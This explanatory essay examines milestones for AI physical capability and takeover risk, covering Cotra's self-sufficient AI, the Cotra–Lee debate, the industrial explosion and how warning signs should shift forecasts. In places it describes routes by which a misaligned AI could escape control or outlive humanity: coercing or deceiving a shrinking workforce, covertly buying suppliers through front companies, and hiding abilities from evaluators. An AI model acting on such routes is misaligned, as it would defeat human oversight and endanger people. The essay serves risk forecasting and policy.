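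Cotra proposed the milestone in Planned Obsolescence because she finds the term AGI too vague to be worth arguing about. The writer Dean Ball had recently claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine, but she didn't think this was the most interesting disagreement. Her milestone is clearer because it depends on whether AIs still need people to do work such as repairing power lines.

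Whether an AI population needs humans depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to operate every robot a power station would need, but if the station still relies on human engineers, so does the AI. Cotra sees this as an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work almost as soon as they can, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks adding at most a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

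### What the machines would have to do

Robots would first have to take over the maintenance that people do today. They would have to repair or replace worn-out cooling pumps, leaking roofs and failed transformers, as well as each other.

Making more copies of the AI would be fairly easy at first. The AIs could write more efficient code or train smaller models that do the same work, which would fit more copies onto the chips they already had. Once those savings ran out, they would need more chips. Cotra describes how robots would mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and construct buildings for the finished chips and new power stations to run them. Every step needs robots, along with tools made by other factories.

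Over a longer period, the AIs would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and cope with heat and pollution from their own factories. They might also have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks all this would take new science, eventually far beyond what humans know, and could lead to the microscopic machines discussed in the previous section.

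Some of these jobs are more urgent than others. If the AIs could repair a power station but not make a chip, they would keep running until their chips wore out. If the chips lasted ten years and the AIs needed five to learn how to make new ones, the AIs would survive even if they weren't self-sufficient when people died. Cotra allows for something like this when she says that AIs without enough robots might find a creative solution. An AI that wanted to outlive people would only have to be confident of becoming self-sufficient before its supplies ran out. That would be a huge gamble, but people can't rely on an AI with the wrong goals to be cautious.

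### Extinction and control

Cotra studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and she chose this milestone because an AI would have to reach it before it could kill everyone and survive. She also considered forecasting when AI systems could take over if they worked together, but found that more confusing because people disagree about what counts as a takeover.

She acknowledges that her choice has limits, since AI systems might rule while they still depend on people, or might become self-sufficient by manipulating or threatening people into building what they need. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before trying to align and control AI systems.

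AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, illustrates both points. By December 2027 its most advanced system, Agent-5, advises senior officials who talk to it for hours every day. It could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gains power by giving good advice and trading favours. Robots become important later, when only a few niche human industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy. If events followed that order, people would lose control before AI reached this milestone and could do without them.

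The concept can still help people look for earlier signs. Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned AI would eventually become self-sufficient, because an AI that tried to take over soon would have to take steps toward self-sufficiency. For example, it might buy a supplier of chip-making equipment through a front company or stockpile spare parts that no customer had ordered.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

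Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no question, and Cotra expects a period when nobody knows the answer because robots do most of the work and a few people do jobs that may or may not be essential. In another Planned Obsolescence post, from spring 2026, she described a more gradual scale based on how an industry's output would change if its people or its machines disappeared.

- **Adequacy** is the point at which the machines could produce something, however little, without any people.
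- **Parity** is the point at which losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the point at which output would rise if the people left.

Farming has not reached adequacy. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines, but would fall by 100% if the farmers disappeared, because the tractors and harvesters would sit idle. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow a chess program down.

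Between these extremes, a laboratory might make 100 units of progress a month, but only 30 without its human researchers and 20 without its AI systems. It has passed parity, because the AI systems matter more than the people, but it has not reached supremacy, because the people still help a great deal. AI 2027 describes a company in this position in June 2027. Removing its human researchers would halve the rate of research. Its AI systems make algorithmic progress ten times faster, so removing them would cut that progress by about 90%.

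Cotra applies the scale to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. Her term "AI production" covers everything needed to make and run AI, from power stations to chip factories. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that it already had. But her best guess was that a research effort left entirely to AI agents would get stuck within weeks. She thought parity in research might take another couple of years, and supremacy less than a year after that. Counting from spring 2026, these estimates put the three research milestones at roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031.

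Production comes later, on her account. The AI systems produced by automated research would need far less data to learn skills such as operating a robot or running a mine. Progress in production would then depend mainly on deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. This is the most doubtful step in the argument, because it assumes that better research in computers would quickly overcome robots' shortage of practice in the physical world.

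Adequacy in production is almost the same as self-sufficient AI, so Cotra's forecast for self-sufficiency is a reasonable guide to when adequacy will arrive. The only difference is that self-sufficiency also requires replacing chips as fast as they fail. Machines that made one chip a year without people would be adequate, but they would not be self-sufficient if 1,000 old chips failed in the same year.

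Both points would be hard to observe. Nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could barely run it, so adequacy could pass unnoticed. A chipmaker could test for it by running a factory without staff for a weekend, but few parts wear out in that time, and the factory would still receive chemicals and electricity from companies staffed by people. Supremacy in production would be hard to miss. Cotra expects that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to.

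### Ten years or fifty

In their 2026 debate, Cotra said self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could easily come sooner, while Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is his experience with delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why. He suspects some combination of unreliable parts, the need for maintenance staff and thin profits, and doesn't think any major breakthrough was missing.

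This is fair evidence that a working robot can take a long time to spread. It is weaker evidence about AI production, because students can walk to the cafeteria instead of using a sidewalk robot, whereas chipmakers can't keep up with demand. Cotra and Lee spent much of the debate on whether that difference matters.

#### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the job and rarely write it down. Other industries also rely on tacit knowledge, and AIs could be more intelligent than any engineer and still lack it.

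Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on these jobs before any such disaster, because automating them is profitable. She adds that the AIs may become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the jobs badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her ten-year forecast assumes that companies automate physical work while AI becomes much more intelligent.

The first answer is stronger if automation proceeds normally, because the AI would learn the settings while the people who know them were still at work. But an AI that killed everyone early would have to find the settings by trial and error, on machines that break when the settings are wrong, while its remaining chips aged. Lee's thought experiment is therefore a better argument against a sudden attack than against Cotra's date.

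#### Tasks spread across the world

Lee's second argument is that people are needed in many different places. Someone has to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawl under buildings to connect them. If a factory needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't.

Clara Collier, who interviewed them, added that chip factories depend on thousands of suppliers and that nobody has much reason to automate the more obscure ones. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs. She compares them to language models, which learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. If robots learn the same way, nobody will need a separate project for telephone poles.

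The comparison works for learning a job but not for being where the job is done. A language model running on a computer in Iowa can serve a customer in Chile, but a robot has to be in Chile. Even if robots could do everything, one would have to be built, shipped to and charged at each of these sites, and many would stand idle for most of the day.

#### Whether the last jobs are worth automating

Collier suggested that automating a chip factory would be much more profitable than automating lunch deliveries. Lee wasn't sure, because replacing the staff would save thousands of salaries but he doubted the machines would run much faster. He assumed that most routine tasks in such factories were already automated and that people mainly repaired things.

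Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, already can't supply as many as AI companies want. Lee agreed that extra factories would be very profitable, but thought the shortage might be of expertise, which would bring them back to tacit knowledge. According to Collier, attempts to build chip factories in America have run into this problem because too few people have the right training.

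Profit is a good reason to expect machines to do most of the work in AI production, but not all of it. Companies will first automate the tasks that are most valuable and cheapest to automate, and may leave the rest to people for a long time. If a technician visits a remote relay station twice a year, a robot stationed there permanently makes no commercial sense, but an AI that planned to outlive people would need one. Paying to automate jobs that people do more cheaply would therefore be suspicious, though governments might also do this to prepare for war.

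### Counting the people machines still need

Cotra calls full self-sufficiency a pretty late milestone and thinks weaker versions will probably matter more for policy. The most useful one is the number of people who would have to stay alive and at work to keep the AI systems going. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions. Her proposed map of AI production would let researchers track this number as it falls.

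Suppose AI production now requires 10 million people working full-time. If machines take over 99% of the work, 100,000 people are still needed. At 99.9%, 10,000 are needed, and at 99.99%, 1,000. Someone who tracked only the percentage would see it rise by less than one percentage point while the number of people needed fell from 100,000 to 1,000.

That fall would shift power from the workers to the AI. A hundred thousand workers in dozens of countries would be hard to threaten or deceive at once, and they could shut the AI down by stopping work together, but a thousand could fit in one guarded compound. Cotra points out that an AI that needs only thousands or hundreds of people could rely on a small number whom it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides.

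The simple calculation probably understates the number of people needed, for the reason Lee gives. If 50,000 sites each need a person for half an hour a day, at unpredictable times, the work adds up to about 3,000 full-time jobs. But if the sites are far apart, it takes 50,000 people. Unless machines grow the food and run the hospitals, the count must also include the farmers and doctors who support these workers.

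The skills an AI population needs from humans also matter. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that needed only 1,000 people to do unskilled physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, as long as people accepted it, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. His guess is about a future society run by AI, whereas Cotra's own guess of tens of millions is about the present.

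Lee argued that 1,000 human bodies would be too few. If they were enough, the AI wouldn't need humans at all, because it could use 1,000 robots and replace them when they broke down each week. Cotra said she meant millions of robots with only thousands of people to help them, much as a few workers in a nearly automated factory still pick things up and put them down. Lee still thought thousands of people were too few, but he wasn't sure whether the true number was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

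A single total of the people an AI needs would also fail to show how easily it could replace them. Suppose an AI needed 100,000 people, of whom 99,500 could learn their jobs in a day from instructions through an earpiece and 500 had skills that took ten years to acquire. The AI could replace almost any of the 99,500 who refused to work, but a strike by the 500 might stop production. Researchers should therefore count the two groups separately, and the number of skilled workers would be the better measure of how much protection people still had.

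People might also choose to keep the number high. Coefficient Giving's open questions include whether people can make AI systems rely on them more, and whether obstacles in areas such as the semiconductor supply chain could leave a meaningful gap between what AI can do and what it does. A government could, for example, require human staff to carry out certain repairs in chip factories. If every important country did this, it would provide some protection against extinction at low cost. But an AI could still rule the staff, and a competitor that dropped the rule might gain an advantage.

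### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider how fast machines could multiply, rather than whether they could keep AI running without people. Throughout history, a country could build more factories but could not manufacture workers to run them. If AI and robots can replace most skilled human labour, automated factories can build more factories and robots can build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the resulting growth the industrial explosion.

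AI-driven industrial growth has three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, as the section on acting through people described. The second relies on autonomous replicators, which are machines that can make more of themselves, and the third on manufacturing that is precise to the atom. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would set. If wear were negligible, doubling every week would require each machine to make another in about ten days. No factory full of steel robots comes close to this, so such rates presumably belong to the third stage.

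#### An estimate from industrial records

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more cautious estimate. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work, but that there is no superintelligence and no new production technology. The estimate uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. One entry might show how much electricity goes into making aluminium, and another how much aluminium goes into making aircraft. Other tables list the machines and buildings each industry uses.

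Binder replaced human workers with robots and chips in the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries. Binder then used a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested its output, and found that physical output would double roughly every year. Allowing for the time it takes to build things lengthened the doubling time, but it stayed well under two years. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of total output.

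The rate is so high because of reinvestment. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories are of little use without people to work in them, but robots could do that work. Even if an automated economy reinvested only half its output and gave people the rest, it would double every 20 months.

The start would be slower, because today's factories are set up to make consumer goods and there are few of the machine tools that make other machines. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. The boom might create factory jobs for people for a while, as investors competed for anyone who could build.

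The weak point is the assumption that good enough AI makes good enough robots. Binder supports it by noting that people have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the 1940s. Like any teleoperation test, this shows that the machinery can do the work, but not that it can run day and night for years. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. At that rate, Lee's imagined robot, whose elbow motor fails after a week, would have saved about $5,000 in wages by then. Whether the owner made a profit would depend on the cost of the repair, which no one can predict from the input-output tables for robots that don't exist yet.

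#### How fast robots could build robots

A simple sum shows why durability matters so much. Suppose that a robot, with its share of the mines, factories and power stations that support it, can make its equal in one year. Suppose also that robots last five years on average, so that a fifth of them wear out each year. Each existing robot then adds 1 robot a year and loses 0.2, which gives net growth of 0.8 a year. If there are N robots, their number grows at the rate

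dN/dt = (1 − 1/5) × N = 0.8 × N

and doubles in ln 2 / 0.8, or about 0.87 years. That is ten and a half months. At this rate a million robots would become almost 3 billion in ten years.

If the robots lasted only two years, doubling would take about 1.4 years. If they lasted one year, each would wear out just as it finished its replacement, and the population would never grow. If they lasted six months, it would shrink. The population therefore grows only if a robot lasts longer than it takes to make another. Repairs extend a robot's life but take time away from making more robots. If repairs and other work used half their time, each robot would need two years to make another, and with a five-year life the doubling time would rise to 2.3 years.

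One year is a reasonable assumption for a robot's final assembly. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would employ between 40,000 and 120,000 people, or at least 80 robots a year per worker. If robots were as capable as those workers, less than a week's output could replace them all. Most of the work comes before final assembly, in making gears, motors and chips, mining metals and generating power. Whether the explosion is fast, slow or impossible depends on how long a robot would need to do its share of all that work, which nobody has measured.

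Denain and Rivière expect that robots building other robots will eventually shorten their timelines, but only after people have built and deployed the first large waves of capable robots. The first million would still have to come from factories with human staff.

### When people still do one task in a hundred

All these calculations assume that machines do everything. If machines do 99% of the work and people must do the rest, output can still rise to 100 times its original level, because people whose jobs have disappeared can move to the remaining 1%. If machines do a share X of the work, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − X) times its original level. Binder gives the example of people still doing one task in 20, which allows 20-fold growth, and expects that people would have found a way to automate the remaining tasks by then.

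A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings. If each doubling takes 0.87 years, growth could continue for almost six years before reaching the limit. For growth to keep the same pace after that, the share of work that needs people would have to halve every ten and a half months.

The same limit applies to research. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* describes a case with 200 activities in AI research, of which AI is vastly better than people at 150, moderately better at 40 and not much better at ten. If those ten make up at least 1% of the workload, research can speed up by a factor of at most 100. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. An AI that chose better experiments could loosen the limit somewhat, because it would need fewer of them.

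The last 1% of tasks, then, hardly slows growth for years in an economy where people are willing to work. But an AI that wants to do without people must automate any of those tasks that are essential, because production stops if nobody is alive to do them. An AI that rules through a limited number of people can keep producing, but it needs more people to grow unless it automates more tasks. In the earlier illustration, 100,000 people could sustain AI production at its present size, and doubling production without further automation would take 200,000. Each extra recruit might refuse to work, so human refusal would limit the AI's growth long after it had stopped threatening the AI's existence.

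#### Whether part of the economy could grow by itself

The LessWrong post *the economy is a graph not a pipeline* disputes the limit. The formula assumes that every industry must grow in step, but a country that makes ten times as much steel doesn't need ten times as many lawyers. The post describes a hypothetical core of automated mines and factories that make their own machines. This core could expand independently of the industries that still need people, buying a few things it couldn't make, such as semiconductors.

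A commenter objected that the economy is too tightly connected for a core of it to supply itself. Nearly everything needs steel, concrete and copper, or needs something else that does. Such a core would have to contain most industries and would be at least as large as a big country's economy, so the usual limit would apply inside it. The post's author conceded that the limit would hold at first, but expected it to disappear once enough of the core's supply chains were self-contained. Both agreed that separating such a core would be hard, and disagreed mainly about how small it could be. Nobody in the discussion had an estimate.

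Redesigning products could reduce the number of jobs robots would have to learn. People still have to install the flexible bundles of wire in cars, for example, because robots handle soft things badly. Some electric cars now use rigid metal conductors for their high-voltage parts, which machines can stack and bolt together. Refrigerator makers avoid handling sheets of foam by producing the foam inside the walls. An industry that served only machines could go much further, since it wouldn't have to make anything for human comfort. An estimate based only on the jobs people do today may therefore be too high.

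Buying semiconductors from outside suppliers is sensible for a business, and would let most of the industrial explosion happen while thousands of people in Taiwan kept making them. But if an AI killed those people, it would lose its source of the chips it runs on, and even a vast and growing population of robots would eventually have nothing to control it.

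## Which milestones are circular and which inform

An easily observed milestone can still be a poor warning, because the danger may arrive without it or at the same time. The table compares the seven milestones on both points. In each row, "the danger" means the use of physical ability listed in the second column, so a "no" for survival leaves open whether an AI could do harm or gain power. The lead times are rough judgements. The sixth milestone has two rows because laboratories and microscopic machines differ so much.

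| Milestone | Bears mainly on | Could the danger come without it? | Could it come without the danger? | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI organises people to do physical work | Power and harm | Yes, through robots or hacked machines | Yes, if the AI is an honest manager | Perhaps years for power; little for harm |
| 2. Robots wash dishes and cars drive themselves | Survival, weakly | Only without ordinary robots | Yes; driving largely has | Probably many years |
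| 3. Robots handle unfamiliar objects | Survival | Only without ordinary robots | Yes | Years at present rates of production |
| 4. Language models operate unfamiliar machines | Harm, later power | Yes, through people | Yes, if safeguards hold | Months for harm |
| 5. Large fleets of capable robots | Power | Yes, if enough people obey the AI | Yes, if no AI can control many of them at once | Years if factories must grow first; none if an update makes existing robots capable |
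| 6. Laboratories run without people | Harm | Yes, with technicians who don't know the purpose | Yes, with good screening | Little or none |
| 6. Microscopic machines copy themselves | Survival | Yes, with enough ordinary robots | Hardly | Days or weeks |
| 7. AI needs no humans | Survival | No | Yes, if the AI has the goals people intended | None |

Only the last milestone is strictly necessary for the associated danger, and it gives no lead time. An AI could bypass any of the others, so their absence can't prove that people are safe. It can still be evidence of safety, but that evidence is weaker the more likely an AI is to bypass them.

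### Three faults

Some milestones are circular by definition, because the description already contains the danger, as with robots that could defeat every army.

Other milestones sound harmless but are circular in practice, because any AI able to reach them would already be dangerous. Suppose somebody decided to start worrying once an AI had designed, financed and built a chip factory with no human help. An AI that could raise the money, win the permits and solve the engineering problems could probably use the same abilities to do many worse things.

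A milestone can also come too late, when less time remains than people need to respond. Whether it does depends as much on the response as on how quickly the machines improve. Six months is plenty of time for a company that only has to delay a release, but far too little to negotiate a treaty.

Self-sufficient AI is circular as a warning of extinction, because Cotra designed the milestone to describe what an AI would need to outlive everyone. As a warning that AI might rule people, it comes too late. Someone who thinks no lasting takeover is possible while AI depends on people would not consider it too late, but for them it is even more circular, because reaching it removes the last obstacle to takeover as well as to extinction. These faults matter little for Cotra's own purpose of making forecasters' disagreements visible. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that a self-sufficient AI population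 might exist within five years, and bets that many people who say AGI has already arrived would find that absurd.

Microscopic machines that copy themselves are probably circular in practice, because they may need science far beyond what humans know. This would change if human biologists developed them in small steps with modest help from AI, since the machines might then exist before any AI could take over.

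People who disagree about robots would judge the third milestone, handling unfamiliar objects, differently. On Lee's view it comes early, because he expects another 10 to 20 years between a good prototype and enough affordable robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of AI 2027, expects superintelligence to come first. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes superintelligent systems that are limited because they cannot affect the physical world directly. They devote vast resources to robotics, convert car factories as governments did in wartime, and create a robot economy within months. If he is right, robots become good because a superintelligent AI improves them, so the milestone is circular in practice.

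A large robot fleet is not a circular milestone, because people buy robots for their own reasons and a million robots could run harmless software. Such a fleet would give years of warning if Lee is right about the bodies, but perhaps none if Cotra is right about the software.

The remaining verdicts depend on how the milestone is worded. An AI that gets 20 strangers to build garden sheds has none of the faults as a warning about power, because running a state is much harder. It may come too late as a warning about harm, if a couple of laboratory assistants would be enough to cause that harm. A laboratory that runs for a month without staff is too late a warning about harm for the same reason, although it would be an early sign that machines were becoming able to maintain themselves.

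A language model that can operate unfamiliar machines is unusual because its developer can test it before anybody else gets access. The developer therefore has some control over the lead time. If it finds the ability in a new model, it can hold the model back until the safeguards are ready, provided that nobody steals the model and no competitor releases a similar one.

The dishes and driving milestones have none of the three faults, but they are only loosely connected to the danger. The strength of that connection is a matter of degree and is easier to discuss with numbers.

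### What a sighting should change

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the danger is near, say within five years, and you watch for a particular robot milestone over the next two years. The milestone has a 60% chance of appearing in those two years if the danger is near, because a dangerous AI would usually need robots, and a 20% chance if it is not.

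Now imagine 1,000 worlds that fit this description. The danger is near in 200 of them, and the milestone appears in 120 of those. It is not near in the other 800, and the milestone appears in 160. The milestone therefore appears in 280 worlds altogether, of which 120 are dangerous:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

So seeing the milestone should raise your estimate from 20% to 43%. The milestone doesn't appear in 720 worlds, and the danger is near in 80 of those, so its absence should lower your estimate to 11%. This would be a good indicator because either outcome should change your estimate.

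The argument that human hands suffice implies that a dangerous AI would rarely need robots. If so, the milestone might have a 25% chance of appearing when the danger is near and a 20% chance when it is not. Seeing it would then raise the estimate of danger from 20% to 24%, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to 19%. After two years without a capable robot, you should be almost exactly as worried as when you started.

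This is why two careful people can draw different conclusions from the same clumsy robot. They could agree on how clumsy it is and on the arithmetic, but disagree about whether the right figure is 60 or 25, and watching robots will not settle that disagreement.

Circular milestones look better than they are in this kind of calculation. Suppose a milestone appears only when the danger is near, but appears early enough to be useful in only 5% of those cases. If your initial estimate of the danger is 20%, seeing the milestone makes you certain, while not seeing it lowers your estimate only to about 19%. Someone who judged milestones by how convincing they would be on the day they appeared would rank this one highest, even though it would fail to warn people in 95 of every 100 dangerous cases.

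### Whether AI has a fire alarm

People who propose a milestone presumably hope that others will agree it is time to act once machines reach it. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such moment of agreement will come.

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concludes that fear of looking foolish holds people back more than doubt about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has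 heard it too.

One view is that AI will only ever produce ambiguous warning signs. The impressive feats that machines achieve first tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, so someone can always reply that the feat was easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Likewise, if a robot folds a stranger's laundry next year, it may mean that robots are becoming generally capable, or only that folding laundry was easier than people supposed.

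Yudkowsky had also asked a panel of leading AI researchers for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences where common sense determines what a pronoun refers to. Researchers had reached about 70% on these within months, and language models now solve them easily. Nine years later, no robot is known to put dishes away reliably. Both feats had seemed about equally unlikely to experts within two years, so their sense of difficulty was a poor guide to which one machines would manage first.

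The practical danger is delay. The *October 2017 Newsletter* of MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, quotes his warning that people who wait for certainty will act "too late to help much, in the best case".

Katja Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, agrees with about half of his essay and doubts the rest. She doesn't think fire alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. She suspects that alarms help mainly by waking people up or alerting those who haven't seen any smoke. Societies also don't usually wait for one decisive event. For example, governments began to ban the gases that damage the ozone layer after a few scientists had worried, investigated and persuaded others. She thinks embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it.

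She admits that the process may not be good enough for AI. It takes time, so it suits someone who expects danger in 20 years much better than someone who expects it in two.

Grace's most useful point for choosing milestones is that people design fire alarms and decide in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everybody should then do. A person who writes such a rule years ahead doesn't look frightened, and neither does the person who later follows it. A government could decide today what it will require when a laboratory first runs for 30 days without staff. Nobody would then have to convince a sceptical minister that the laboratory was frightening.

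This answers the part of Yudkowsky's argument about embarrassment but not the part about easy feats, because whoever writes the rule still has to guess which feats will matter. A badly chosen rule could do harm if people relaxed because it hadn't been triggered.

### Three years or fifty

In November 2026 Christiano opened the first of three lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He meant a takeover in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the American military. On Patel's podcast (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed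 down.

Lee's median for self-sufficient AI is 50 years. This forecast and Christiano's three years could both come true, because Christiano's is about who is in charge and Lee's is about who repairs the power stations.

Christiano's argument also depends little on robots. According to Patel, he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that the world Christiano describes is much the same as the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing. In the example with invented numbers, Christiano is close to the person who writes 25 instead of 60.

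The real opposition comes from people who doubt that AI could seize power at all. Steckler wrote *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) after AI agents had escaped from restricted environments, hacked companies and probed government websites. He takes these events seriously but doesn't think they foreshadow rogue AI overthrowing governments by force, which he considers much harder than many people suggest. Less than two weeks later, Christiano said that recent months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad. These events are the kind of disputable warning sign that Yudkowsky described.

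Grace suggested that a famous scientist's warning resembles a fire alarm more than any technical advance does, because somebody else takes responsibility for judging the danger. The headline of Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, calls the lectures "a three-year alarm bell". But such a warning persuades only people who trust whoever gives it, so everyone else needs something they can check.

#### What would change their minds

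Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI systems increasingly do the work of developing AI, which would make progress faster and faster. Robots that stayed clumsy would hardly count against this forecast. The natural evidence against it would be a year or two in which AI did far more of that work but the models improved no faster than before.

The passing of time would only slowly weaken the case for his forecast. Suppose a reader is evenly split between his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a sceptic's 2%. If developers press on at full speed and the year passes without superintelligence, the reader should still give the one-in-three forecast about a 40% chance of being the better one. He could be badly wrong without this becoming clear until 2028 or 2029.

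Lee is watching for humanoids to spread rapidly, but that would change only his view of when AI could survive alone. He would presumably worry more about AI gaining power only if he saw workers carry on with a job after they had guessed what it was for.

Cotra would push her dates back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, but only for the route that depends on robots. The biological route would remain open. She would also like to know why robots lack good hands. If $100 million would buy an excellent one, the problem is too little demand. If nobody could build one at that price, the problem is a lack of knowledge, which is harder to fix with money. Encouragingly, Cotra and Lee agree on most of what to watch in robots, even though their forecasts are 40 years apart.

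An observation cannot help settle a dispute if both sides expect it. In the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, and Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much. Seeing such robots in 2027 would therefore not help decide which of them is right.

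An experiment in which an AI organises strangers would be much more useful for Christiano and Lee. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano expects an AI to recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against one another. Christiano adds that a person on the street may be unable to tell whether AI is causing the trouble or a government or company is abusing AI. Lee relies on workers noticing and talking. A good experiment would therefore give the strangers conflicting accounts of who was in charge and record whether they stopped work, asked somebody or carried on. The route to power that Christiano describes would look harder if most of them stopped, while Lee would lose one of his best reasons for calm if most carried on.

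### Staged demonstrations and hidden ability

Naming a milestone changes how likely somebody is to reach it. Yudkowsky recalls that when the panel answered his question, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, was in the room, so everyone knew that if they named something too easy, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it. Benjie Holson's household tests had a similar effect, since a company trained its robot on them within months. A robot that practises for a famous test shows less about robots in general than one that passes without preparation, though there is nothing dishonest about practising.

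Staging, such as hiding the person who steers the robot, is worse. Strict rules like those of the 2022 bet are the usual defence. But if the two sides of that bet disagreed about whether a demonstration qualified, they would email the first author of the paper, blog post or video and ask. Barnett and Besiroglu trusted that person's best judgement. Many researchers would deserve that trust, but the rule is still a weakness because few people are neutral about their own robot.

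If companies can stage demonstrations, an apparent success provides very little evidence that the danger is near. In the invented example, the good indicator has a 60% chance of being reached if the danger is near and a 20% chance if it is not. If there is also an even chance that somebody publishes a convincing fake whenever robots have not reached the milestone, the chance of an apparent success rises to 80% if the danger is near and 60% if it is not. Seeing one then raises the estimate that the danger is near from 20% to 25%, whereas a success known to be genuine would raise it to 43%. If no success appears, real or fake, the estimate falls to 11%, the same as it would without fakes.

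Some people will have the opposite incentive. If a law imposes costly duties on any laboratory that runs for 30 days without staff, an owner can avoid them by sending somebody in on day 29 to press a button. A company might also report that no person works on its production line while 50 people abroad steer the robots. A rule therefore has to count everyone the work depends on, including those working remotely, and exclude anyone it doesn't need.

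A misaligned AI might also hide its ability, for example by fumbling plates on purpose. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to suit what they believe the evaluator wants. If dangerous systems hid a physical skill half the time, the chance of seeing the good indicator when the danger was near would drop from 60% to 30%. Not seeing it would then lower the estimate only to 18%, so most of the reassurance would be gone.

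The teleoperation test would still show what the robot's body can do, but not how skilled its software is. That makes it useful to track figures that a single model has little power to disguise, such as how many robots customers have bought, how many repair staff a factory employs, or how often a laboratory calls a technician. Companies can lie about these figures, but auditors have long experience checking payrolls and invoices.

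### Trends and thresholds

Most of these figures change by degrees, whereas a threshold is either reached or not. Suppose a robot breaks or endangers a dish in 32% of tests, and this failure rate halves every six months. Someone waiting for the rate to reach 1% gets no signal for two and a half years, while someone who tracks the rate can see after one year that 1% is probably about 18 months away.

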